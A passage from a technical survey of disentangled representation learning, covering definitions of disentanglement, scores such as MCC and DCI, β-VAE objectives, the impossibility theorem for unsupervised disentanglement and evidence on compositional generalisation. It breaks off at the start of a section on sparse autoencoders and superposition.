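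Colour shows why a part may need more than one latent. Higgins and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the grid world, and it learned one latent each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. But the colour latent was a line, so the first and last hues ended up at opposite ends, although they are neighbours on the colour circle. A continuous code with a single number can avoid this only by giving some different hues the same value. Two latents can store the hue as a point on a circle. With twelve hues, each step turns the point by 30 degrees, for example from (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5), and the same matrix performs every step. This code preserves the structure of colour better than the line, but it breaks the rule of one latent per factor.

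The parts also need not line up with individual latents. Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, can vary freely, and the latents are z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 always adds (1, 0.5) to the code, and raising z₂ by 1 adds (0.5, 1). Each factor has its own direction, so the code satisfies the symmetry definition even though both latents respond to both factors. Higgins and colleagues say their definition agrees with modularity, but this holds only if one reads the code along those directions. The definition therefore fits the view that directions, not single neurons, are the right units for reading activations.

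Some properties that seem separate do not count as separate under this definition. For example, turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. Rotations about the three axes therefore do not form independent subgroups, and the code needs a single part for orientation.

The definition depends on how one splits the group. One could treat horizontal and vertical position as a single part, which suits a task that only needs to separate position from colour. With six hues, colour itself can be split in two, because every colour change is a combination of two-step and three-step jumps. (The four-step cycle that Higgins and colleagues use as their example cannot be split this way.) Some splits mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues assume that a "natural" split is available and suggest that a learner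 could find it by acting on the world. The definition itself does not determine which split is natural, so it leaves open what the factors are.

### Recovery up to reordering and rescaling

Research on identifiability assumes that true factors exist and asks how closely a code matches them. Some differences are harmless. If the factors are colour and size, a code that gives three times the size and minus twice the colour still has one latent per factor, in a different order and on different scales. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, compare three degrees of recovery:

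- In the strictest, each latent is one factor multiplied by a constant.
- A looser version allows each latent to be any smooth, invertible function of one factor, such as its hyperbolic tangent.
- The loosest of the three allows any invertible linear mixture of the factors, plus a constant.

Independent component analysis, an old method for separating mixed recordings, can achieve the strictest kind of disentanglement. The data must be an invertible linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of which is normally distributed (Cunningham, 2026, *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*).

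### Independence and linear readability

Cunningham defines a disentangled code as one whose latents are statistically independent, so knowing one latent gives no information about the others. Wang and colleagues note that most models and scores make the same assumption. But a code can have independent latents and still mix the factors. Suppose two independent factors follow normal distributions with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation of 45 degrees. If the latents are the rotated factors, they are still independent, but each combines both factors equally. This is a simple example of why unlabelled data are not enough to find the factors.

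Disentangled latents can also be statistically dependent. If most squares in a dataset are red, a code that perfectly separates shape and colour has dependent latents, and forcing them to be independent would distort it. Wang and colleagues describe methods that drop the independence assumption and model the causes of the dependence. In one example, the position of a lamp and the angle of a pendulum together determine the position and length of the pendulum's shadow.

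Linear readability, another separate property, requires only that a linear probe can recover each factor from the code, possibly by using every latent. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) explained disentangling partly in these terms but added that the probe should ideally depend on only a few elements of the code. Without that condition, the rotated code would pass, because a linear probe can reverse a rotation. A code can also fail the test without mixing factors. If a latent is the cube of a normally distributed factor, a linear probe explains only 60 per cent of the factor's variance.

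| Code | One latent per factor | Symmetry definition | Reordering and rescaling | Independent latents | Linearly readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, each multiplied by a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlated factors, each multiplied by a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent factors, each cubed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two independent normal factors, rotated by 45° | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
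| Hue as a point on a circle | No | Yes | No | No | No |

### When some factors determine others

All of these definitions are harder to apply when the factors depend on each other, as they do in an electrical circuit. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so changing one of these quantities always changes at least one of the others. A test that changes a single factor and checks whether a single latent changes therefore cannot be run on these three quantities.

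The symmetry definition requires choosing which quantities count as independent. If current and resistance are chosen, doubling either one doubles the voltage, so a latent for voltage responds to both subgroups and cannot have a part of its own. If current and voltage are chosen, a latent for resistance has the same problem.

Joshi and colleagues add temperature, which determines the material's resistance. The circuit then has four measurable quantities, but only two can vary freely. A code with a latent for each quantity recovers all four, while a code with latents only for temperature and current recovers two, from which anyone who knows the physics can calculate the others. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the code alone.

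### Four scores

A score compares a code with known factors on a sample of data. Some scores need experiments in which researchers fix or change one factor at a time, for example to test whether a classifier can predict the fixed factor from the codes. The four scores below need only the values of the factors z₁, …, z_d and the latents ẑ₁, …, ẑₘ.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) assigns a different latent to each factor so that the correlations are as large as possible, and averages their absolute values:

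MCC = (1/d) × max over π of Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

Here π runs over all such assignments. If the code has fewer latents than factors, the average covers only the matched pairs.

Linear R² is the share of a factor's variance that a linear probe explains, averaged over factors:

R² = (1/d) × Σⱼ [1 − (mean squared error for zⱼ) / (variance of zⱼ)]

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced DCI in 2018. Its letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a probe to predict each factor from the whole code and records how important latent i was for predicting factor j, as a number aᵢⱼ ≥ 0. Dividing by the latent's total importance gives the shares pᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖ. The disentanglement part, DCI-D, measures how concentrated these shares are:

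Dᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ) / log d

DCI-D = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ

The weight wᵢ is latent i's share of all the importance in the table. A latent that matters for only one factor has Dᵢ = 1, and one that matters equally for all of them has Dᵢ = 0. With two factors and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, Dᵢ is 0.28, so the score falls steeply even when one factor clearly dominates. Completeness does the same calculation for each factor across latents, so it measures compactness and is unrelated to the completeness of attributions. Informativeness measures how well the probe predicts the factors, and *DCI-ES* (2022) points out that this depends on the probe's flexibility.

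The mutual information gap (MIG) uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For each factor, it takes the two latents with the most information about that factor and compares them:

MIG = (1/d) × Σⱼ [I(zⱼ; best latent) − I(zⱼ; second-best latent)] / H(zⱼ)

H(zⱼ) is the total uncertainty about the factor. MIG is used as a disentanglement score, but it mainly measures compactness. If two latents each store colour exactly and nothing else, the gap for colour is zero. If one latent has four values, for small red, large red, small blue and large blue, and the other latent is constant, the gap is 1 for both colour and size, although the code mixes them completely.

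The scores measure different properties, so they can rank models differently. Locatello and colleagues found that they do not always agree on trained models. Researchers often choose a score by custom. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 on identifying factors, and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG.

### Rotating and mixing two factors

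Suppose two independent factors have the same variance, and a code rotates them by 45 degrees, so that the latents are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. A linear probe can undo the rotation, so R² is 1. Each latent has a correlation of 1/√2 with each factor, up to sign, so MCC is 0.71. Each latent is equally important for both factors, so DCI-D and MIG are both 0.

Now take the latents z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂, and let ρ be the correlation between the factors. The correlation between each latent and its main factor is

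(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

For independent factors, this gives an MCC of 1/√1.25 = 0.89. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, it gives 1.45/√2.15 = 0.99. The encoder is the same in both cases, and raising z₂ by 1 still raises the first latent by 0.5. MCC rises because the two factors are so strongly correlated that a mixture of them also correlates strongly with each one.

The table adds DCI-D, with the sizes of an ordinary linear probe's coefficients as the importances.

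| Code | Correlation of factors | R² | MCC | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45° | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45° | 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mixed with weights 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Mixed with weights 1 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

How much an inflated MCC matters depends on how the code is used. Treating the first latent as z₁ rarely causes errors as long as the factors stay correlated in the same way. It becomes a problem when someone changes one factor on its own, or when the correlation is different in new data.

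### Tests with constructed codes

Joshi and colleagues studied such failures systematically. They sampled known factors and computed the codes from them with fixed formulas instead of training encoders, so poor training could not explain a misleading score. In most experiments, they used five factors and 1,000 samples and averaged the results over five runs.

One experiment varied the correlation between factors while keeping the code fixed. For linearly mixed codes, MCC rose to as much as 0.97, close to the score of a perfect code. The paper also states that MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between two factors approaches 1 or −1, however the code mixes them. This is true of most mixtures but not of the 45-degree rotation, whose MCC falls as the correlation rises because its second latent is the difference between the factors, which cancels out the part they share.

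DCI-D scored mixed codes lower than perfect ones, but even moderate mixing reduced the score to nearly zero, about the same as for a useless code. MIG had the opposite fault to MCC. Its score for a perfect code fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99, because each latent then carried information about several factors.

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors because correlation doesn't affect it. But R² is also 1 when the latents are any invertible linear mixture of the factors. It can show that the factors are linearly readable from the code, but not whether each factor has its own latent, which MCC is supposed to measure.

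In another experiment, the codes kept some factors perfectly and left out the rest. With nine of ten factors missing, MCC was still 1 because it scored only the matched pair. Joshi and colleagues also report a perfect DCI-D in this case, and prove that the score approaches 1 in large samples, because the one remaining latent has importance for only one factor. However, one of their plots shows DCI-D declining steadily as factors disappear. The probe may account for the difference. Tree-based probes commonly rescale importances to sum to 1 for every factor, even those the probe cannot predict. The remaining latent would then appear equally important for all ten factors.

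Linear R² does reflect the loss, falling to about 0.1 when only one of ten independent factors remains. It also stays close to 1 for some harmless omissions, such as when the missing factor is the cube of one that the code retains. But when the missing factor depended on two retained ones, as voltage depends on current and resistance, every score penalised the omission as if information had been lost. A linear probe cannot multiply two latents, but a flexible probe with enough data should be able to, so this failure may be due more to the probes than to regression scores in general.

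### Codes with many more latents than factors

Sparse autoencoders produce codes with thousands of latents or more, while researchers can usually label only a few factors. Having many latents can by itself raise MCC. For example, the two factors rotated by 45 degrees give an MCC of 0.71. Adding the latents 0.92z₁ + 0.38z₂ and −0.38z₁ + 0.92z₂ raises it to 0.92, because each factor is now matched to one of the new latents, but all four latents still mix both factors.

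DCI-D also rises with the number of latents per factor. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, it went from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten for linearly mixed codes. One likely reason is that a probe with more latents available can use different ones for different factors. The score would therefore favour a wide code over a narrow one even if the wide code had separated nothing.

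Wide codes can also score too low. Joshi and colleagues built codes that divide a factor's range into intervals, with one latent active for each interval. For size, a sparse code might use separate latents for small, medium and large squares. Each latent concerns only size, and together they show which interval it falls in, but no single latent tracks the whole range. As the number of latents per factor grew from two to ten, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, although DCI-D stayed near 1. The low MCC is correct if disentanglement requires one latent per factor, but it is a false negative if disentanglement requires only modularity.

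MCC can also be high by chance, because with enough latents, some will correlate with a factor in a small sample even if the code is pure noise. Joshi and colleagues found that random codes had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples, and they advise against trusting MCC when there are more than a tenth as many latents as samples. Linear R² stayed near zero for random codes because the probe was tested on samples it had not seen in training.

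For very wide codes, though, the ratio of latents to samples is a poor guide to the chance level. Joshi and colleagues derive a chance level of roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m latents and n samples, which depends much more on n than on m. Their theoretical value of 0.48 for a ratio of one half corresponds to ten latents and 20 samples. With 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives about 0.05. With the same 4,096 latents but 400 samples, it gives about 0.20, which is enough to distort a comparison but far below 0.83.

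That formula assumes that correlations behave roughly as they do for normally distributed data, which may not be true for rarely active latents. Suppose a labelled concept appears in just one of 400 texts, and each of 16,384 latents is active on one text chosen at random. About 41 latents will be active on the concept's text by chance, and each will correlate perfectly with the concept. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code of the same size. For sparse codes, shuffling each latent's values across texts gives a better comparison than uniform noise, because it preserves how often each latent is active.

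Even a score well above chance covers only the labelled factors. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition often applies only to toy datasets whose factors researchers chose in advance. If a sparse code has 16,384 latents and researchers label ten concepts, MCC evaluates only ten latents. A high score would show that those ten track the concepts, but the other 16,374 could still be thoroughly mixed.

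## Training for disentanglement and the limits of unlabelled data

The scores for disentanglement all require known factors, but most methods for training disentangled codes don't. Researchers train the model on images alone and add a term to the training objective that should make each latent encode one factor. Nearly all of these methods are variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE).

### The variational autoencoder and its objective

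An ordinary autoencoder turns an image into one fixed code. The encoder of a VAE instead outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent, and the program draws the latent's value at random from the normal distribution they describe. The decoder turns the drawn code z into probabilities for the pixel values. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images x:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

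The first term measures reconstruction. It is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over random draws of the code. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It compares q(z|x), the encoder's distribution for this image, with the prior p(z), which researchers choose in advance. The usual prior makes the latents independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one latent, the divergence is then

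½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, because the latent's distribution for this image then matches the prior. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 it is about 2.3. Each latent that describes the image precisely therefore adds to the loss.

The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies this price by a constant β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

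### Why a higher β is meant to separate factors

A simplified calculation shows how penalising precision can favour one latent per factor. Suppose the images vary only in the position and size of a square, and both factors follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. If a latent's values have an overall standard deviation of 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, its average KL divergence is −ln σ, and the decoder's average squared error for the factor it stores is σ². Suppose also that errors in position add 50σ² to the reconstruction loss, because a misplaced square gets many pixels wrong, while errors in size add 2σ².

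With β = 1 and one latent per factor, the best noise levels are 0.1 for position and 0.5 for size, and the total loss is 4.00. Rotating the code by 45 degrees mixes both factors equally into each latent. Noise in either latent then affects both factors, so the model can't encode position precisely without also encoding size precisely, and the lowest possible loss rises to 4.95. Raising β to 4 increases the gap between the two codes fourfold, from 0.95 to 3.8, which strengthens the preference for separate latents.

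The preference for the separated code depends on errors in some factors raising the loss more than errors in others. If errors in position and size raise the loss equally, the rotated code has the same loss as the separated one for any β.

A higher β also makes the reconstruction worse. At β = 4, the best noise level for position doubles to 0.2 and the best level for size reaches 1, so the size latent carries no information and the decoder draws every square at the average size. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) reports the same trade-off in trained models. Reconstructions were generally better with a smaller β, and models with β = 12 tended to draw small ellipses as circles.

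Christopher Burgess and colleagues explained the effect of β in terms of capacity. A network that can pass on only a little information will specialise in the factor that reduces the reconstruction error most, which is position in this example. Their AnnealedVAE replaces the KL term with γ|KL − C|, where γ is a fixed weight, and raises the target C slowly from zero. The encoder should then learn position first and size later, when it has enough capacity for both.

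### Penalising dependence between latents

Locatello and colleagues show what the KL term contains by averaging it over the data:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, and q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A β above 1 therefore penalises both the information the code carries about the image and the departure of q(z) from the prior. Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih argued that penalising this information is neither necessary nor desirable for disentanglement.

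Because the prior treats the latents as independent, KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) splits further:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The sum on the right compares each latent's own distribution with its prior. The other term, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), is the total correlation, which is zero only if the latents are independent. For two normally distributed latents with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.83.

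FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih, 2018) and β-TCVAE (Ricky Chen et al., 2018) keep the ordinary VAE objective and subtract γ times the total correlation. Both methods estimate the total correlation because nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic model. FactorVAE shuffles each latent's values across images, which destroys any dependence between latents, and uses a second network to compare the shuffled codes with the real ones. β-TCVAE uses a sampling formula that is easy to compute but biased. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push q(z) as a whole towards an independent distribution.

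Such penalties often don't directly constrain the code that researchers go on to use. They apply to codes drawn at random, but researchers usually represent an image by its vector of means. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the drawn codes but raised that of the means, except in DIP-VAE-I, which constrains the means directly. Noise can produce this pattern. If the means of two latents are both 0.1 times the same factor, they are perfectly correlated, but after adding independent noise with a standard deviation close to 1, the drawn values have a correlation of only 0.01.

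Even a perfect penalty on dependence would accept a rotated code for two independent normal factors, because its latents are independent too.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is more than a weakness of one penalty. Their theorem and the argument they build on it need these premises:

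- There are at least two factors, and they are independent, so their joint density is p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ).
- Some process P(x|z) turns the factors into images, and the learner assumes nothing about this process.
- The learner sees only the images. It has no labels and no information about which images belong together.

The theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of the factors z unchanged but mix them completely. Almost everywhere, a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z).

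A second world could have the true factors ẑ = f(z). Its process for making images first undoes f and then proceeds as in the first world. Both worlds produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a learner that sees only images must return the same code in both. If that code has one latent per factor in the first world, every latent responds to every factor in the second.

With two normal factors, the function f can be a simple rotation. Let z₁ be the position of the square and z₂ its size, both measured from their averages, with standard deviation 1. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Take the rotated factors

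ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

A square with (z₁, z₂) = (1, 1) has (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) = (√2, 0). The sum of squares is 2 in both cases, so the two worlds produce this picture equally often. In the second world, raising ẑ₁ moves the square right and enlarges it, and raising ẑ₂ moves it left and enlarges it. Even infinitely many images contain no evidence for choosing position and size over ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, though most people would find position and size more natural.

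The theorem also covers factors that are not normally distributed. If two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, a rotation turns the square of points into a diamond, which a learner could detect. A curved map avoids this by replacing each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotating, and converting the results back to percentiles. The point (0.9, 0.5) first becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). The new coordinates are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones.

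This is why independent component analysis works for linear mixtures but not for arbitrary nonlinear ones. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone cannot identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture. Locatello and colleagues describe their theorem as consistent with that result, and they add an explicit construction of latents that are completely entangled with the original ones. Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, cite a more discouraging result by Buchholz and colleagues, which is that even a learner that knows the exact distribution of the factors cannot recover them, because a smooth map can slide points along lines of equal density, as the rotation does.

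Disentanglement may still succeed in practice despite the theorem. A β-VAE favours codes that let it set the noise for each factor separately, and this preference may suit a particular dataset. But if two different sets of factors could have produced the same data, the β-VAE cannot disentangle both. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs assumptions about the data as well as the model, and that researchers should state them.

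### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how much the existing methods achieve in practice. They used six methods (the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two DIP-VAEs) on seven datasets of simple images, with six penalty strengths. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the initial weights. All models had the same architecture and ten latents.

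The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent was due to the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than a run with a good one because of the seed. The six penalty strengths were fixed in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values, but runs with identical settings would still have varied.

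Reconstruction error, the KL term and other quantities that need no labels showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores, so they could not be relied on to pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings carry over. They chose the best-scoring setting for one seed and compared a model trained with it on another seed against a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset and by the same score, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the score changed too.

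Locatello and colleagues then tested whether disentanglement has a practical benefit, since later tasks should need fewer labelled examples if the code is disentangled. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The ratio is an imperfect measure, because a code that gives 40 per cent accuracy with either number of examples gets a perfect score of 1. They also warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so codes trained with labels might show a benefit. They reached the same conclusion in an extended 2020 study with over 14,000 models and eight datasets.

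### Extra information that makes factors identifiable

Later methods drop one of the theorem's premises. Some give the learner more than single images, for example an auxiliary label. The label records an image's circumstances, such as when or where a camera took it, but not the values of its factors. Time-contrastive learning uses the time segment as its label, and the identifiable VAE can use any observed variable.

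Suppose position and size both have a variance of 1 by day, but at night the variance of position rises to 4. The rotated latents are independent by day, but at night their correlation is −0.6. A learner that requires independence under both labels can therefore reject this rotation. Curved mixtures are harder to exclude and need more labels. According to *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026), the theorems for these two methods require more than 2d labels for d normal factors, so ten factors need at least 21 labels. The factors must also be independent under each label, and their distributions must vary enough from label to label.

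Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, put many such results into one framework, based on how the log-density of the latents changes between labels. In the example, the night value minus the day value is

log p(z|night) − log p(z|day) = 3z₁²/8 − ln 2

which depends on position alone. Any alternative set of latents that explains the images under both labels must give each image the same difference. If the alternative latents are also independent under each label, the difference must be a sum of separate functions of each latent, and the rotated latents fail because z₁² contains the product ẑ₁ẑ₂. Yi and colleagues use the same quantity to determine when models that agree on the observed labels must also agree on a new one, such as dusk. This happens only if the match between the differences extends to the new label, so identifying the latents by day and at night does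 not automatically guarantee correct predictions for dusk.

Training on paired examples can rule out the rotation by requiring few latents to change within each pair. If the square moves by 1 between two otherwise identical images, one latent changes in a separated code, while the rotated latents change by 0.71 and −0.71. The method assumes that each pair differs in only a few factors and that, across the pairs, every factor sometimes changes without the others. Consecutive video frames can supply pairs without human labelling. But if a car in the video grows in the picture whenever it moves to the left, the frames cannot be used to separate position from size.

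### Assumptions about how factors produce data

Other methods still use single unlabelled images but make stronger assumptions about how they are generated. Sparse-mechanism methods assume that each factor affects only some of the measurements. Suppose one factor drives two sensors and another drives two different sensors. The true factors have four links in total, but rotated latents have eight, because each affects all four sensors. A method that minimises the number of links can therefore reject the rotation. The sparsity assumption suits some scientific instruments better than pictures, where colour and size affect many of the same pixels.

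Wu assumes instead that the latents form several normally distributed clusters and that the decoder is piecewise affine (linear plus a constant shift on each piece), as ReLU networks are. No affine map other than the identity may leave the distribution of the latents unchanged. A single round cluster fails this condition because it can be rotated, but two clusters of different shapes usually meet it. Wu proves that, under some further conditions on the decoder, the data then determine the decoder and the latents up to an affine map. Getting one latent per factor also requires the factors to be independent within each cluster. The theorem is about the exact distribution of the data and does not show that training on a finite sample will find the right model.

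Barin-Pacela and colleagues allow any smooth, invertible process, but recover the factors less precisely. They assume that the density of the factors jumps sharply at certain values, for example at a size above which squares become rare, whatever their position. A smooth map can bend such a boundary but cannot remove it. If the boundaries for all factors form a suitable grid, a learner can work out which cell of the grid each image belongs to, but not the exact position and size within the cell. The factors may also be correlated, as they often are in real data.

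All of these assumptions are difficult to check because they concern factors or processes that nobody observes. A theorem that restores identifiability guarantees a correct code only if its assumptions hold, and a wrong assumption may lead to a code that looks clean but is wrong.

### Independent component analysis on a trained network

Training for disentanglement may be unnecessary. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) train an ordinary network and then apply linear independent component analysis (ICA) to its latents. They distinguish statistical identifiability, where repeated training runs give the same latents up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, where those latents also match the true factors.

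Their structural result requires the data-generating process to roughly preserve distances, so that the size of any change in the factors limits the resulting change in the image from above and below. The decoder must do the same, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. The latents are then close to the true factors except for a rotation, a reflection and a shift. These conditions rule out curved maps like the one for uniform factors, which stretches distances without limit near the edges. ICA can find the remaining rotation if the factors are independent and not normally distributed, but it still could not do so for position and size in the two-Gaussian example.

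Nelson and colleagues compared this procedure with specialised methods on four datasets. The table gives average scores for modularity, compactness and explicitness (how well the code as a whole captures the factors).

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

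ICA greatly improved the plain autoencoder and gave the best average modularity, though not the best compactness. On the only dataset of real photographs, which shows a robot set-up, the β-TCVAE had the higher modularity, 0.51 compared with 0.44. Nelson and colleagues used labelled factors to choose among trained models, as earlier comparisons had done, so the scores are a best case, not what someone without labels could expect.

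Their larger test used OpenPhenom, a network trained on microscope images of cells. Researchers had disabled a gene in some of the cells. The images also vary for technical reasons, such as differences between experiments, and these "batch effects" can hide biological effects. Nelson and colleagues trained a classifier to tell altered cells from untreated ones on 80 per cent of the laboratory plates and tested it on the rest. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random untreated one, so chance performance is 0.5.

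Averaged over the six reported genes, the AUROC was 0.690 for the original latents. Whitening, which removes correlations between the latents and gives them equal variance, raised it to 0.717, and whitening followed by ICA raised it to 0.733. The control, whitening followed by a random rotation, gave only 0.703. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, but the classifier consisted of decision trees, which test one latent at a time, so it benefits when a single latent carries the relevant signal. A linear classifier can undo a rotation and would have much less to gain.

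ICA's advantage over whitening was consistent but sometimes tiny. For the gene PLK1, the results were 0.815 with ICA and 0.811 with whitening. This suggests that ICA found more useful axes, but nobody knows the true factors in these images, so the experiment cannot show that each latent follows one of them. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption about distances is hard to test.

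### Whether people understand disentangled codes better

Disentangled codes help with interpretation only if people can use them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) tested this by asking participants to adjust a model's latents until its output matched a target image. This is a better test than asking whether a latent looks meaningful, because participants succeed only if they can predict how the model will respond.

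Performance on the task distinguished disentangled models from entangled ones on both artificial data and handwritten digits. After the task, participants felt that they understood models with known, interpretable latents much better than plain autoencoders. They did not feel this difference when they had viewed one latent at a time instead. In the digit study, the labels that participants gave to a plain autoencoder's latents included "791".

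These results are good evidence that separate latents help people control a small generative model, but they do not show that people would find the latents as clear when the images have hundreds of factors.

### New combinations of familiar factors

Researchers also hoped that disentangled models would handle new combinations of familiar features. A model that stores colour and shape separately, and has seen red triangles and blue squares, should be able to draw a blue triangle. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported an early success, in which a model retrained on handwritten digits without certain combinations, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, could still reconstruct them. But Montero and colleagues object that this experiment did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled model might have done equally well.

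Their 2021 study made that comparison by training ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on two sets of artificial images, leaving out progressively larger sets of factor combinations. In the easiest test, the training data lacked one narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner. In a harder test, the data lacked every square in the right half of the picture, although squares appeared on the left and other shapes on the right. A further test removed everything on the right, so the models had to extrapolate and not just recombine what they had seen.

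All models passed the easiest test, where the entangled models tended to reconstruct the images slightly better, but all failed the two harder tests. Given a square on the right to reconstruct, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

The most informative test gave a decoder the true factor values instead of a learned code. Even with this perfectly disentangled input, the decoder also failed to draw the missing combinations. Giving a decoder separate inputs doesn't ensure that it processes them independently. The training data contained no squares on the right, so nothing in it determined what the decoder should draw for that combination.

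In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) asked whether the encoder fails as well. To get highly disentangled codes, they gave the model two images and an instruction such as "take the shape from the second image and everything else from the first". This form of paired supervision worked, and the models they examined typically had alignment scores above 0.95. But when the encoder received a square on the right, which was not in the training data, it placed the square among the codes of shapes it had already seen there. The code was disentangled only for the combinations in the training data. On images of a robot arm, the misplacement was milder, but codes for new combinations still varied more than codes for familiar ones.

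Whether a model can produce an unseen combination also depends on which factors are combined. Montero and colleagues mention a model by Higgins and colleagues that drew a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling without having seen that combination. Each of those factors sets the colour of a separate part of the picture, whereas shape and position together determine the same pixels. A decoder could therefore draw the room by handling each region separately, without a general ability to recombine factors.

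Later work has mostly confirmed the negative result. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained classifiers to recognise new combinations of shape and size from the codes. Accuracy was often no better than guessing, and even lower with a linear classifier. Every model did well when the test images were a random sample with no new combinations, so the new combinations caused the difficulty. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes the early positive findings as not robust, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) attributes failures of this kind to memorisation and shortcuts.

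The structure of the code can still matter despite this evidence. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) calls earlier evidence mixed or limited and asks instead what must be true of a classifier's activations if it generalises to new combinations. The requirement in its title is compatible with the failures that Montero and colleagues found, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. The requirement also concerns directions rather than individual latents, so a network could satisfy it with every factor spread over many neurons.

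## How sparse autoencoders turn activations into features

The models that Locatello and colleagues trained had ten latents each, and every image got a value for all ten. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has thousands or millions of latents, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any one input. The main argument for such a wide code is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If that is true, a code as narrow as the layer cannot have a latent for every feature.

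### Two features in one number

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which a layer consists of one number and has to store two features. Let f₁ be 1 if an image contains something red and 0 otherwise, and let f₂ do the same for squares. The two are independent, and each is present with probability p. The layer stores

h = f₁ − f₂

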